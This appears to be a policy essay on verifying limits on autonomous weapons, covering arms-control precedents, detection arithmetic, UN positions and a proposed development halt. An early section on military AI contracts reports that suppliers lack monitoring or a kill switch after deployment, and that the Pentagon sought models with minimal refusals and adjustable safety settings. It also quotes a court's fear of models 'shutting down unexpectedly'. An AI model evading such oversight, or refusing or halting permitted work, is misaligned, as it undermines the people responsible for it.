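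The contract is weaker than OpenAI's summary of it. The published clause forbids independently directing autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The main policy is Directive 3000.09, which requires "human judgment". The Congressional Research Service explains that this does not mean manual control of the weapon, so an autonomous weapon that passed the department's own review might fall outside the clause. OpenAI says the contract holds the department to the laws and policies of early 2026 even if they change later, but in the published extract only the sentence about testing gives the directive's date.

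Anthropic had less ability to check. In April, it told the appeals court that it had no visibility into its model Claude and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed it, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026) explains that the company was answering the charge that it might interfere with military systems. The defence was sensible, but it also means that Anthropic could not have seen whether the department was keeping to the limits. The limits depended on the contract and on whatever safeguards the model contained on delivery.

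Coe and Vaynman's trade-off also arises between an army and its own supplier. A company that can watch every request learns about military operations, and one that can block requests might stop the model in the middle of a battle. The appeals court took the risk of interruption seriously, and its majority opinion refers to the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" (quoted in Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Letting the supplier keep sealed logs for a later audit, but not interrupt the model, would address part of that concern.

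Google seems to have accepted even less control. The Next Web reports that under Google's contract for classified work, the AI "should not be used for" autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The Jerusalem Post relays a report, which Reuters could not verify, that the contract also gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions and requires it to help adjust its safety settings on request. In Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner criticised the wording as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

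Customers also resist safeguards inside the models. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, cites records showing that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". A supplier that refuses such a request can lose the contract, as Anthropic did, to one that accepts. The army can also build the small recognition networks on its drones without any of these companies.

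The legal dispute over Hegseth's two designations of Anthropic, made under different laws, is still open. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views. The judge also blocked the government-wide ban and an order barring military contractors from any business with Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record of its reasons "slim". On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one and found no retaliation. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and that the request was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed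 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree to rehear it. Unless the full court reverses the decision, the department can keep Anthropic out of the military contracts that the designation covers.

The ruling does not stop companies from negotiating limits, but it makes insisting on them riskier. Congress may be better placed to check, since the department cannot replace it as it could a supplier. A fiscal 2025 law requires the department to report to the defence committees every year through 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes an October proposal for new reporting requirements for large AI contractors. Foreign governments would gain little from either measure unless Congress published what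 it learned, and even then they could not verify it.

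## Is a limit worth agreeing if cheating might go undetected?

Inspectors, intelligence agencies and suppliers could each catch some violations, but a careful army could probably hide others. Sceptics conclude that a limit on autonomy would restrain only the countries that keep their promises. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created to advise the US Congress and president, made this argument in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* (2021).

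The Commission opposed a global ban partly because "compliance could not be verified". It saw no feasible technical way for states to show each other whether a weapon was autonomous. Inspectors would need to see the code at short notice, and owners would consider that too dangerous. The Commission also expected Russian or Chinese promises to be empty, so a treaty would mainly put pressure on the United States and its allies.

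The Commission's often-quoted phrase "currently technically unverifiable" comes from a recommendation that the defence and energy departments lead research into ways of checking weapons without revealing their secrets. One of its ideas was for weapons to produce records that inspectors could authenticate and spot-check, much like the glass boxes that Gubrud and Altmann had proposed eight years earlier. The Commission also left open the possibility of regulating specific types of weapon once an agreement to do so could be verified.

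The Commission did not insist on verification for every promise. It wanted the United States, Russia and China to declare that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons. It admitted that nobody could verify these declarations, but thought they could still be stabilising, because a country has less reason to automate its own launch decisions if it believes its rivals have not automated theirs. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed a similar principle in November 2024, with no way to check compliance.

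The Commission called this situation a prisoner's dilemma, but its reasoning fits an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other shows it too. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, so an unverifiable promise is worth little. Limits on autonomous weapons may be closer to a true prisoner's dilemma, because many governments would like a drone that keeps hunting for targets after losing its communications link, whereas few want a computer to be able to start a nuclear war.

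### What the United States says now

The Commission's judgement was advice, not official policy, and no later American statement seems to have replaced it with a new finding on verification. The government has mostly given other reasons for opposing a treaty. AFP's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021) reported that Washington rejected a binding agreement in December 2021 and proposed a voluntary code. The State Department told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was still not the right time to negotiate a treaty. According to the outlet, the United States feared that a treaty would hold back useful technology only in countries that complied.

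In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the United States wrote that it had not been persuaded that security concerns called for new arms control measures. But it said automatic logs could help investigators examine how a weapon had performed and how people had used it.

*US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) describes the latest US position, set out in a working paper of 4 November 2026. The United States proposed five more years of work on a non-binding instrument, which states could update more quickly than a treaty. It also argued that nobody had established that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate or need new prohibitions. A government that holds this view has reason to oppose even a perfectly verifiable ban. Better verification would answer one of the Commission's objections, but it might not change the US vote.

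### How likely detection has to be

A limit can deter cheating without making detection certain. Suppose that a government gains G by cheating if nobody detects it, and loses L if somebody does, both compared with keeping the rule. If the chance of detection is p, then on average:

result of cheating = (1 − p) × G − p × L

Cheating does not pay when this is negative, which means:

p > G / (G + L)

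| Gain from undetected cheating | Chance of detection needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| A quarter of the loss | More than 1/5 |
| Equal to the loss | More than 1/2 |
| 4 times the loss | More than 4/5 |
| 19 times the loss | More than 19/20 |

In the earlier example, the treaty organisation checked 100 of an army's 1,000 attack records and had an 88 percent chance of catching the army. That would be enough to deter it even if the gain were four times the loss. If reviewers recognised only half of the false records, the chance would be 64 percent, which would be enough only if the gain were less than about 1.8 times the loss. If they recognised one in ten, the chance would be 18 percent, and the loss would have to be more than four and a half times the gain to deter the army.

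Detection deters only if it leads to a penalty. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how small the penalty can be. Scharre and Lamberth recount that Russian tests of forbidden missiles became known in 2012 and that the United States formally accused Russia in 2014. Russia did not stop, and the treaty ended in 2019. Russia had complained since 2007 that the treaty did not bind China, so losing it was not a severe punishment. If a state expects to lose almost nothing when caught, detection must be nearly certain to deter it from cheating.

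The chance of exposure also depends on how long the cheating lasts. A secret programme with a 20 percent risk of exposure each year has a 67 percent chance of being exposed within five years. An army that loads new software onto permitted drones the night before a war runs the risk only once, and it may no longer care about sanctions after the war begins.

The required certainty rises with the weapon's military value. Soldiers can already kill other soldiers with rifles, artillery and piloted drones, so a drone that hunts people by itself may add relatively little. But a swarm that could disable an enemy's air force might decide a war. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled 117 small drones into Russia and used them to damage or destroy strategic bombers at their bases. President Zelensky said each drone had its own operator. An army that did not need operators could attempt such an attack with thousands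 of drones, and no sanction is likely to outweigh the gain from a successful first strike.

This suggests that states could accept weaker verification for a ban on targeting people than for a limit on large swarms. But the difference may be smaller than it looks, because autonomous weapons that target people could be very valuable on a front where infantry are the main targets and jamming cuts drones off from their pilots.

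Potential victims can also reduce the gain from cheating by using concrete aircraft shelters, nets and guns, which work against both autonomous and piloted drones. A country with good defences can accept a less certain detection system, because a surprise attack would achieve less. Nitze's standard reflects the same idea, since it depends on whether the honest side can respond in time to deny the cheat its benefit.

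### Limits that had no inspectors

If unverified limits always failed, history should contain few successes. The record is mixed.

| Limit | How a violation might come to light | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding bullets (1899) | Wounds and recovered bullets | Armies have mostly complied |
| Biological weapons (1972) | Outbreaks, defectors, intelligence | The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
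| Blinding lasers (1995) | Eye injuries | No army is known to have fielded them |
| Anti-personnel mines (1997) | Mines in the ground, injuries | Parties destroyed tens of millions, but some have left |
| Cluster munitions (2008) | Unexploded bomblets, injuries | Parties have complied well, but one has left |

Neither the 1899 declaration against expanding bullets nor the ban on blinding lasers has routine international inspections. Police forces and hunters use expanding bullets, which flatten in the body and cause larger wounds, but armies generally do not. Scharre and Lamberth note that the United States never joined the declaration and has used the bullets in some hostage rescues and counterterrorism operations. They think that many armies could build blinding lasers, and attribute the success of that ban partly to its narrowness. It still allows armies to use lasers to dazzle an enemy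 temporarily.

The success of the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers is weak evidence that a limit on autonomy would last. An army would gain little by breaking either ban, because it has lawful weapons that do nearly the same job. Violations would also be noticed, since a surgeon can recognise an expanding bullet and soldiers would know if a laser had blinded them. But someone wounded by a drone cannot tell whether a person ordered the attack.

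Sceptics can point to the secret weapons programme that the Soviet Union continued under the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and President Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that he had believed the Americans were running a similar one. The convention provided for no inspections that could have exposed the Soviet programme or confirmed that the United States was complying.

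Even so, American compliance was not obviously a mistake. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones. So it gave up little by complying while its rival cheated. A country that gave up autonomous swarms while its rival secretly built them could lose much more.

The Mine Ban Treaty is a closer comparison, because it distinguishes weapons by who sets them off. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) explains that the treaty bans mines that explode when a person approaches or touches them, but not mines that a soldier detonates by remote control. Some mines, such as the American Claymore, work either way. A soldier can switch one from remote control to a tripwire in minutes, yet more than 160 states accepted the rule.

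Outside investigators can detect violations of the Mine Ban Treaty partly because mines, unlike autonomous attacks, leave distinctive evidence. In January 2023, Human Rights Watch reported that Ukrainian forces, although bound by the treaty, appeared to have scattered thousands of small anti-personnel mines around Izium the year before. Its researchers interviewed witnesses and saw remains of the mines and of the rockets that carried them.

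### Leaving openly

The recent trouble with these treaties has come mainly from withdrawals. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to withdraw from the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty that December, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five cited the threat from Russia, which never joined either treaty. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in both.

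The five governments debated withdrawal in public, won votes in their parliaments and gave the required six months' notice. Finland had destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012 and would have to replace them. Nothing suggests that any of the five had been cheating. This is some evidence that democracies take such limits seriously even without inspectors. But the withdrawals also show that even perfect verification cannot keep a limit in force once its parties decide they need the weapon.

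These countries would have gained little from secrecy, since a minefield deters an invader only if he knows or suspects it is there. But six months' notice would give an enemy time to prepare for a swarm built for a surprise attack, so a government that wanted such a swarm would have a much stronger reason to cheat than Finland had with mines.

Under the Mine Ban Treaty, a country at war also cannot complete its withdrawal until the fighting ends. Ukraine therefore announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no provision for suspension. A treaty on autonomy with the same clause would keep countries legally bound by the limit during a war, when they would most want to escape it. Without the clause, an attacker could give notice of withdrawal before invading, but the notice would warn its neighbours, which secret cheating would not.

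### Why some limits last

Scharre and Lamberth looked for patterns in attempts at arms control from antiquity to 2022. They count an agreement as successful if it restrains what states do, even if a few states break it. In their account, success depends on whether states want a limit and whether they can make it work.

Whether states give up a weapon depends most on its military value. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering than poison gas, yet nuclear powers have kept them while most states have given up gas, because gas is much less useful. Autonomy is valuable because it lets drones work through jamming and means an army doesn't need an operator for each attack. This is a strong argument against a general ban.

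States weigh a weapon's usefulness against how horrible it seems. Blinding lasers threatened a new kind of injury, but an autonomous drone causes the same wounds as a piloted one. Opponents of autonomous weapons object instead to letting a machine decide whom to kill, and to effects nobody can predict. The United States argues that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians. A notorious attack may change opinion. Governments did not fully grasp the horror of gas until armies used it. States have also limited weapons that might make a crisis more dangerous, which could be an argument for restricting large swarms.

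Successful limits are usually simple. "No gas" is easier to apply than a rule that permits gas in some circumstances. A ban on autonomous attacks against people comes closest to that simplicity, while a general standard of human control is much vaguer. The ICRC's proposed wording, "presence, proximity or contact", repeats wording from the Mine Ban Treaty's definition of a mine, which may help because new limits often build on older ones.

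Scharre and Lamberth favour rules about a weapon's purpose for new technologies, since technical details quickly become outdated. The protocol on blinding lasers, for example, covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind permanently. A rule about purpose would be harder to check for autonomy than the capability test that the GGE chair chose.

Armed forces must also be able to keep the rule in combat. When each world war began, the law required a submarine to warn a merchant ship and provide for its crew's safety before sinking it. A submarine had to surface to do this, and the ship could then ram it, shoot at it or, by the Second World War, report its position by radio. On the day Britain entered that war, Germany ordered its submarines to follow the rules, but it relaxed the order within weeks. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of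 the attack on Pearl Harbor.

A rule that a person must order each attack could fail in the same way if the enemy can jam the order. An exception for drones that home in on a chosen target would relieve some of the pressure to break the rule, since the operator could choose the target before losing the link. It would not help a unit that loses its links before anyone has found a target.

Each side would also struggle to verify that the other was complying with a limit on autonomy. Satellites could count missile silos during the Cold War, but they cannot show whether a drone waits for a human order before attacking.

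The number of countries that must take part adds to the difficulty. Many Cold War treaties needed agreement only between Washington and Moscow. The parts for autonomous drones are cheap and widely available, so a useful limit would have to include many producers. Edwards quotes the campaign group Stop Killer Robots as saying that only about a dozen states oppose a binding instrument, but these include the United States, Russia and Israel. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Russia cited its own earlier paper, which called for balancing humanitarian concerns against defence interests. A treaty without the opposing states would leave out some of the main developers.

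In wartime, fear of retaliation restrains armies more than legal penalties do. Scharre and Lamberth point out that Germany used poison gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against powers that could retaliate with gas. Most advanced armies could respond to autonomous attacks with their own. But an army would first have to know that the attack on it was autonomous, and the threat of retaliation may not deter an attacker that is already losing.

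Governments find it easier to give up a weapon before their armies depend on it. A limit on autonomy is therefore becoming harder to agree as Russia and Ukraine experiment with autonomous attacks and other armies buy similar technology.

A ban on targeting people does better on these tests than the other proposals, mainly because it is simple and resembles an existing rule. It still faces the problems of detection and nonparticipation. A limit on swarms that threaten major forces does worst, because the swarms have high military value and a single undetected violation could be decisive.

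### Whether a norm works without proof

Supporters of a treaty reply that it can change behaviour even if some cheating goes undetected. Human Rights Watch argues that clear prohibitions create a stigma strong enough to influence armed groups and countries that have not joined. Much of a treaty's influence would be inside governments. An officer who wants a munition that finds and attacks soldiers by itself needs money, a manufacturer, a legal review and trained crews. If a treaty banned such munitions, the lawyers could reject the proposal at the first step of the review, without deciding what failure rate is acceptable. Manufacturers would have fewer customers, and crews would train to order each attack themselves.

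These obstacles would do little to stop a government that had decided to cheat and could pick loyal engineers and lawyers. They would be more useful against gradual drift, where each software update leaves the operator a little less to do, though nobody has decided to break the rule. Drift may be the more common danger in armies that generally try to obey the law.

Mines and cluster munitions provide the best evidence for this argument. By 2022, parties to the Mine Ban Treaty had removed or destroyed more than 53 million anti-personnel mines, and no party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions had used the banned weapons, according to Scharre and Lamberth. The United States joined neither treaty but pledged in 2014 not to use anti-personnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula. In 2016 Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, announced it would stop making them, citing falling orders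 and the political climate.

The pressure on outsiders has not always lasted. The United States dropped its pledge on mines in 2020 and restored it in 2022. It then sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. It is also hard to know how much the treaties changed what countries did. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that many countries may have given up weapons they were not using anyway, and American forces had already stopped laying mines on a large scale after 1991.

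Scharre and Lamberth also found that an agreement's legal status had little or no bearing on its success. States broke binding rules on gas and bombing in the world wars, while informal export controls on chemical and biological weapons technology have worked. A non-binding text from the GGE in 2028 could therefore have some effect, although it might give lawyers and courts less to enforce.

In *Considering a Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons*, Trumbull (2024), a former State Department lawyer, doubts that stigma would deter the major powers soon. He expects a sweeping treaty to have little practical effect on them for the foreseeable future because autonomous weapons offer much greater advantages than mines. He also warns that the stigma could fall on lawful weapons, because secrecy would make it hard for an honest owner to prove that its weapon complied.

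Trumbull would start with duties to review weapons, test them and train their users. The United States, India, Pakistan, Turkey and Israel have not joined the protocol that requires legal reviews, so a treaty requiring them would place a new obligation on these states. Other governments could at least ask to see the review procedures and training manuals, which reveal less than source code. Such duties would reduce accidents more than deliberate cheating, and Trumbull acknowledges that many states would reject a treaty containing only these duties because they fear it would legitimise the weapons.

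## Should development stop until compliance can be verified?

Under Trumbull's proposed duties, armies would keep developing autonomous weapons while lawyers and testers examined each one. Some people want development to stop first and to resume, if at all, only when governments can check on each other. Like many opponents of any limit on autonomy, they start from the observation that nobody can yet verify compliance with one.

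### One premise, two conclusions

The argument for stopping has four steps:

1. Nobody can yet verify that states are keeping a limit on autonomy.
2. If development continues in the meantime, armies will come to depend on weapons that no later limit could remove.
3. That would be worse than a halt that some states secretly broke.
4. States should therefore stop development until they can verify compliance.

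The argument against any commitment begins in the same way:

1. Nobody can yet verify that states are keeping a limit on autonomy.
2. A state that keeps a limit may therefore fall behind a rival that secretly breaks it.
3. That would be worse than having no limit.
4. No state should therefore bind itself until it can verify compliance.

A person could accept the second step of both arguments. They divide at the third, which compares the harm of an unrestrained race with the harm of being cheated. For a single country, let R be the harm it expects if everybody carries on, F the benefit it gives up by stopping, and C the further loss it suffers if a rival secretly continues. If q is the chance that the rival does so, a halt is the better choice when:

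F + q × C < R, which means q < (R − F) / C

Suppose that R is 30 and F is 10, in arbitrary units.

| Loss if a rival cheats (C) | A halt is better if the chance of cheating is below |
|---|---|
| 25 | 80 percent |
| 40 | 50 percent |
| 100 | 20 percent |
| 200 | 10 percent |

Nobody knows the real numbers, but the formula shows that the shared premise doesn't settle whether development should stop. If compliance is unverifiable, a government is unsure of q, but q may still be well below 100 percent. The answer also varies with the weapon. A drone that hunts single soldiers may belong near the top of the table, and a swarm that could destroy an air force may belong near the bottom.

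Both arguments also assume that compliance cannot be verified, which is not true of every limit. Nobody can confirm that a drone has no hidden autonomous mode, but an inspector can check its battery or the lock on its trigger, and attack records would expose crude violations. Both arguments are therefore weaker for limits on endurance or on large drones than for a ban on autonomous capability itself.

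### Heyns's call for a pause

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made the best-known call for a halt in a report to the Human Rights Council in April 2013. He asked every state to declare a national moratorium on at least the testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use of lethal autonomous robots. The moratoria would last until states agreed on an international framework for such weapons.

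His list does not name research or early development, although "at least" would let a government include them. A government can adopt or end a national moratorium by itself, without consensus in Geneva.

Heyns accepted that a robot would not kill out of panic or revenge and that autonomous weapons might save lives in some circumstances. But he doubted that these weapons could apply the law of war, feared that nobody would be held responsible for their mistakes, and questioned whether a machine should ever decide to kill a person. Britain replied in the council that existing law was sufficient and that it had no plans to support an international ban. No major military power adopted the moratorium.

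Heyns made the halt depend on a political agreement, not on verification. States could have met his condition with a framework that provided for no inspections.

A month later, Gubrud and Altmann suggested that states first declare that they would forgo developing, testing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. They thought this would set a common goal and "buy time to avoid a runaway arms race". States would add detailed limits as they learned what such weapons could do, starting with the most dangerous ones. The declaration was to be the first stage of a permanent treaty, verified using the glass boxes, so they were not arguing for a pause until verification became possible either.

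### Who wants a halt now

Among parties to the CCW, the Holy See has given the clearest recent support for stopping development. In September 2025 Archbishop Paul Gallagher, who handles its foreign relations, told the UN General Assembly that it supported an immediate moratorium on developing or using lethal autonomous weapons, along with a binding treaty.

Most governments that want a treaty have asked for limits on these weapons rather than a halt to development. At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript, Austria wanted negotiations "to draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable". New Zealand asked for a binding regulatory framework, and Panama for a sixth protocol with both prohibitions and restrictions. Sri Lanka wanted to prohibit weapons that operate outside human control or target people directly. Under these proposals,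 armies could keep developing the weapons a treaty would permit, both during the negotiations and after them.

The Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes a forum in New York where ministers and UN officials called for negotiations to begin in November. Stop Killer Robots (2026) asked governments for a mandate to negotiate a protocol.

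The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to stop the development of some autonomous weapons. The clause it proposed to the GGE would forbid developing autonomous weapons that target people. This would be a lasting ban on some weapons, whereas a moratorium would temporarily stop the development of all of them. ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* (2026) presented the Review Conference as a chance to launch negotiations on a new protocol. After the conference, ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

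Human Rights Watch called for a treaty in two statements. It told the GGE on 4 September that the prohibitions should extend to weapons that target people, but that this could wait for the negotiations (Human Rights Watch, 2026). In November, its *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that a failure to act would leave civilians dangerously exposed.

Russia rejects the idea behind a halt most directly. According to another United Nations transcript, its delegate told the September meeting that Russia saw no convincing case for "preventive additional restrictions or prohibitions" and that the weapons offered big advantages in complying with humanitarian law. A halt is preventive because it applies before anyone has shown that a particular weapon breaks the law.

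The American delegate said the United States wanted a new mandate building on the GGE's report, which he praised for advancing states' thinking about how existing law applies. He did not mention stopping development. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes both Russia and the United States as wanting more freedom to develop such weapons. That is the reporter's description, but it fits the November working paper in which the United States argued that nobody had shown a need for new prohibitions.

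China's position is less clear. In 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them. A 2022 Chinese working paper called some autonomous weapons unacceptable and listed their basic characteristics. Two of these are that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started and that it learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, so banning it would stop very little work. In September 2026 China's delegates supported new rules for emerging technologies and a mandate acceptable to everyone, but did not name any weapon that states should stop developing.

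Turkey's reservation about the GGE's report protected research and development as well as source code. Turkey also did not accept that the report requires constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use, according to the United Nations transcript.

The GGE came closest to stopping development with a paragraph on inherently unlawful weapons, which the chair removed on 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript, he said the matter might return in future negotiations. Published accounts of the November decision do not mention a pause in development while the GGE drafts its text.

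### What the time would be worth

Countries have stopped work on a weapon before agreeing how to verify a ban. In the autumn of 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear tests while they negotiated a treaty. The suspension lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 and set off more than 50 explosions in about two months. It must have prepared that series while the suspension was in force. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but did not begin a large series in the atmosphere until the following April.

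Opponents of a halt can point to the secret preparation, while supporters can point to the three years without tests by those countries and to the treaty of 1963. That treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect the other's explosions from a distance. The end of the suspension was obvious at once because nuclear explosions are hard to miss, but an army could break a halt on autonomy by changing software, which would give no such signal.

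A pause in development would be most useful before armies depend on a weapon. Suppose an army replaces 1,000 drone pilots with 100 people who supervise autonomous drones. If a treaty then required a person to order each attack, the army would have to recruit and train 900 pilots, perhaps during a war. It would also have to change its tactics and its contracts with manufacturers. According to ABC News, activists say that armies have in a few instances used drones that strike independently, but have not introduced them widely. If that is right, most armies could still give them up with little disruption.

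The usual reply is that armies come to depend on weapons that work. If autonomous drones proved much better than piloted ones, an army without them would lose more soldiers, and avoiding dependence would not make up for those losses. This is a good reply for a country that faces an invasion, but it is less persuasive for a country at peace, which can wait a few years without losing anyone.

Supporters of a halt also argue that present systems are too unreliable. Anthropic's chief executive gave this reason for his company's refusal. He also offered to help make the models more reliable, so he objected to fielding such weapons now, not to research. A halt on development would stop work that might correct these faults.

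Trumbull makes the related objection that the real concerns are the quality of the technology and how people use it. He argues that even a weapon that cannot always tell soldiers from civilians may be lawful far from populated areas. For example, a commander could use an unreliable ship-hunting munition in an empty stretch of ocean, but a general halt would forbid this.

Supporters answer that Heyns's moral objection, that a machine should not decide to kill a person, would apply even to a perfectly accurate weapon. They also object to where armies would improve the weapons. Palestine's delegate told the September meeting that developers test such technologies mainly on people in the Global South, including Palestinians, before selling them as "battle-tested". Trials on a range leave many combat conditions untested, so at least some of the errors that engineers learn from will happen in wars.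 A ban on deployment would prevent those errors as effectively as a halt on development.

### Could anyone check a halt?

A halt on development would cover everything from research to use, and outsiders can observe some of these activities much better than others.

| Activity | What outsiders might notice |
|---|---|
| Research on recognising targets | Almost nothing, because civilian laboratories do similar work |
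| Writing an autonomous mode | Nothing, unless an insider reports it |
| Flight tests | Large trials, but probably not ten quadcopters on a farm |
| Production | Factories, which may lawfully be making homing drones |
| Training and deployment | Exercises in which few operators handle many attacks |
| Use in war | Wrecks, intercepted orders, launches without an attack record |

The evidence in the table is weakest for development and improves toward the bottom. A halt on development would therefore require states to verify compliance where verification is weakest, while they are still waiting for verification to become possible.

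Supporters could reply that a temporary halt needs less evidence than a permanent limit, because a country that discovers cheating can resume work. Published budgets also provide some evidence. The Pentagon asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, and a sudden cut in such a request could be a sign of compliance. But much of that money was for vehicles that a halt on autonomous weapons would still allow, and a government that does not publish a detailed military budget could not offer even this evidence.

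One objection to a halt is that countries that comply would lose ground. Part of the concern is that a democracy with an active press might find it hard to break a halt secretly, while an authoritarian rival might find it easy. The country that complied could then fall behind without knowing it.

How far a complying country would fall behind a cheat depends on the weapon. Turning a homing drone into a searching munition takes only a small software change, so cheating is hard to detect but catching up is easier. A country with 50,000 homing drones could write its own autonomous mode soon after discovering a violation, though its drones would probably make more mistakes because it would lack the cheat's months of testing and training. Being able to catch up reduces C in the formula for a long war, but makes no difference if a surprise attack destroys the drones on the first night.

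A halt could also let engineers go on developing defences such as nets, guns, jammers and decoys, which would limit what anyone gained by cheating. The engineers would want realistic attackers to practise against, but remotely operated drones could serve as these in most exercises.

### Jamming and civilians

The military argument against a halt is that no army at war would give up a large advantage for a treaty that might one day become verifiable. Drones in Ukraine show how large the advantage could be. A piloted drone that loses its radio link usually misses. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that letting drones navigate by themselves could raise the share that hit their targets from between 10 and 20 percent to around 70 or 80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, hitting 100 targets would take about 133 drones instead of 667.

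But most of that gain comes from drones steering and homing without a link after a person has picked the target. A halt that applied only to weapons that select their own targets would allow this, so Ukraine could keep most of the benefit. Operators can also control drones through fibre-optic cables, although a cable limits a drone's range and can snag or break.

The exemption would not help when the link fails before anyone has found a target. A drone sent to look for artillery behind the front would have to come home or crash, while a Russian searching munition could continue. A national moratorium like the one Heyns proposed would be particularly hard on Ukraine, because it would not bind Russia. The moratorium might therefore have to let a country suspend it when attacked. With that exception, many wars would begin with at least one side free to use autonomous weapons.

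Opponents also argue that better targeting would spare civilians. Trumbull reports that a minority of states think "smart" weapons generally endanger civilians less than "dumb" ones. He compares autonomy in weapons to the autopilots that have made flying safer. For example, a munition that recognises an ambulance might break off an attack that an artillery shell would complete.

Autonomous weapons are only partly comparable to autopilots. Airlines share accident reports, and their autopilots don't face enemies trying to deceive them. No army has published enough data on combat errors to show that autonomous weapons make fewer mistakes than piloted ones. Even if they do, armies might use them more often and hit civilians in more attacks overall. For example, if 4 percent of 1,000 attacks hit civilians, that is 40 attacks. If autonomy halves the error rate but makes 3,000 attacks possible,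 the number rises to 60. It would fall if the extra drones replaced artillery instead of adding to it.

A halt could keep some of the benefit by exempting software that can only cancel an attack. A person would order the strike, and the drone would abort if it detected a child or a red cross. Engineers could keep improving these detectors. An inspector would still struggle to confirm that a detector's output could never trigger an attack, but the owner could make this easier by separating the circuit that cancels an attack from the one that fires.

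### Would a halt stop research on verification?

Someone has to build and test the verification methods that would end the halt, but most of that work does not require autonomous weapons. Engineers can test glass boxes on ordinary piloted drones with dummy missiles, and Altmann's proposed simulations need no weapons at all. However, testing whether inspectors can detect a hidden autonomous mode requires a system with such a mode hidden in it.

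Negotiators had a similar problem in 1958. That summer, experts from both blocs designed a network of 160 to 170 land stations to detect nuclear tests. They knew little about underground explosions, because the United States had carried out only one large underground test. American underground tests in October, just before the testing suspension, showed that these explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had believed. If the suspension had begun a few months earlier, negotiators might have relied on an inadequate network.

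The research continued without nuclear tests. Seismologists learned much from earthquakes and conventional explosions, and the network built for the 1996 test-ban treaty detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017. Researchers studying autonomy have no equivalent of earthquakes, but they can use simulated attacks and deliberately falsified records.

A halt would need an exemption for verification research, and a dishonest state might use it to hide a weapons programme. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a comparable problem by allowing small quantities of banned chemicals for research on protection. A halt could allow, say, 50 drones with dummy warheads at a declared range, with foreign engineers present. This limit would not prevent a state from copying the software afterwards. It would be safer for an international team to write the hidden modes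 used to test inspectors, since the team could make them poor at finding real targets.

A halt would also change which governments want verification to succeed. At present, a government that opposes limits can cite the lack of verification, and it has little reason to pay for research that would remove this excuse. If development could resume only after someone found a workable method, the governments most eager to develop the weapons would have a reason to fund that research. Governments that wanted a permanent ban might then reject every method as inadequate.

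### What "until verification is possible" could mean

If states halt development until they can verify compliance, they have to specify which limit they want to verify, because the length of the halt could depend on it. Within a few years they might be able to confirm that a person ordered each attack by a large drone. But they might never be able to confirm that a small drone has no hidden autonomous mode, so a halt that required this might never end.

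The parties would also need to agree on a standard for adequate verification. They could choose Paul Nitze's, which requires detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond effectively, or require only that cheating bring no gain on average. Supporters of a ban on targeting people might want to catch single unlawful attacks, which is far more demanding.

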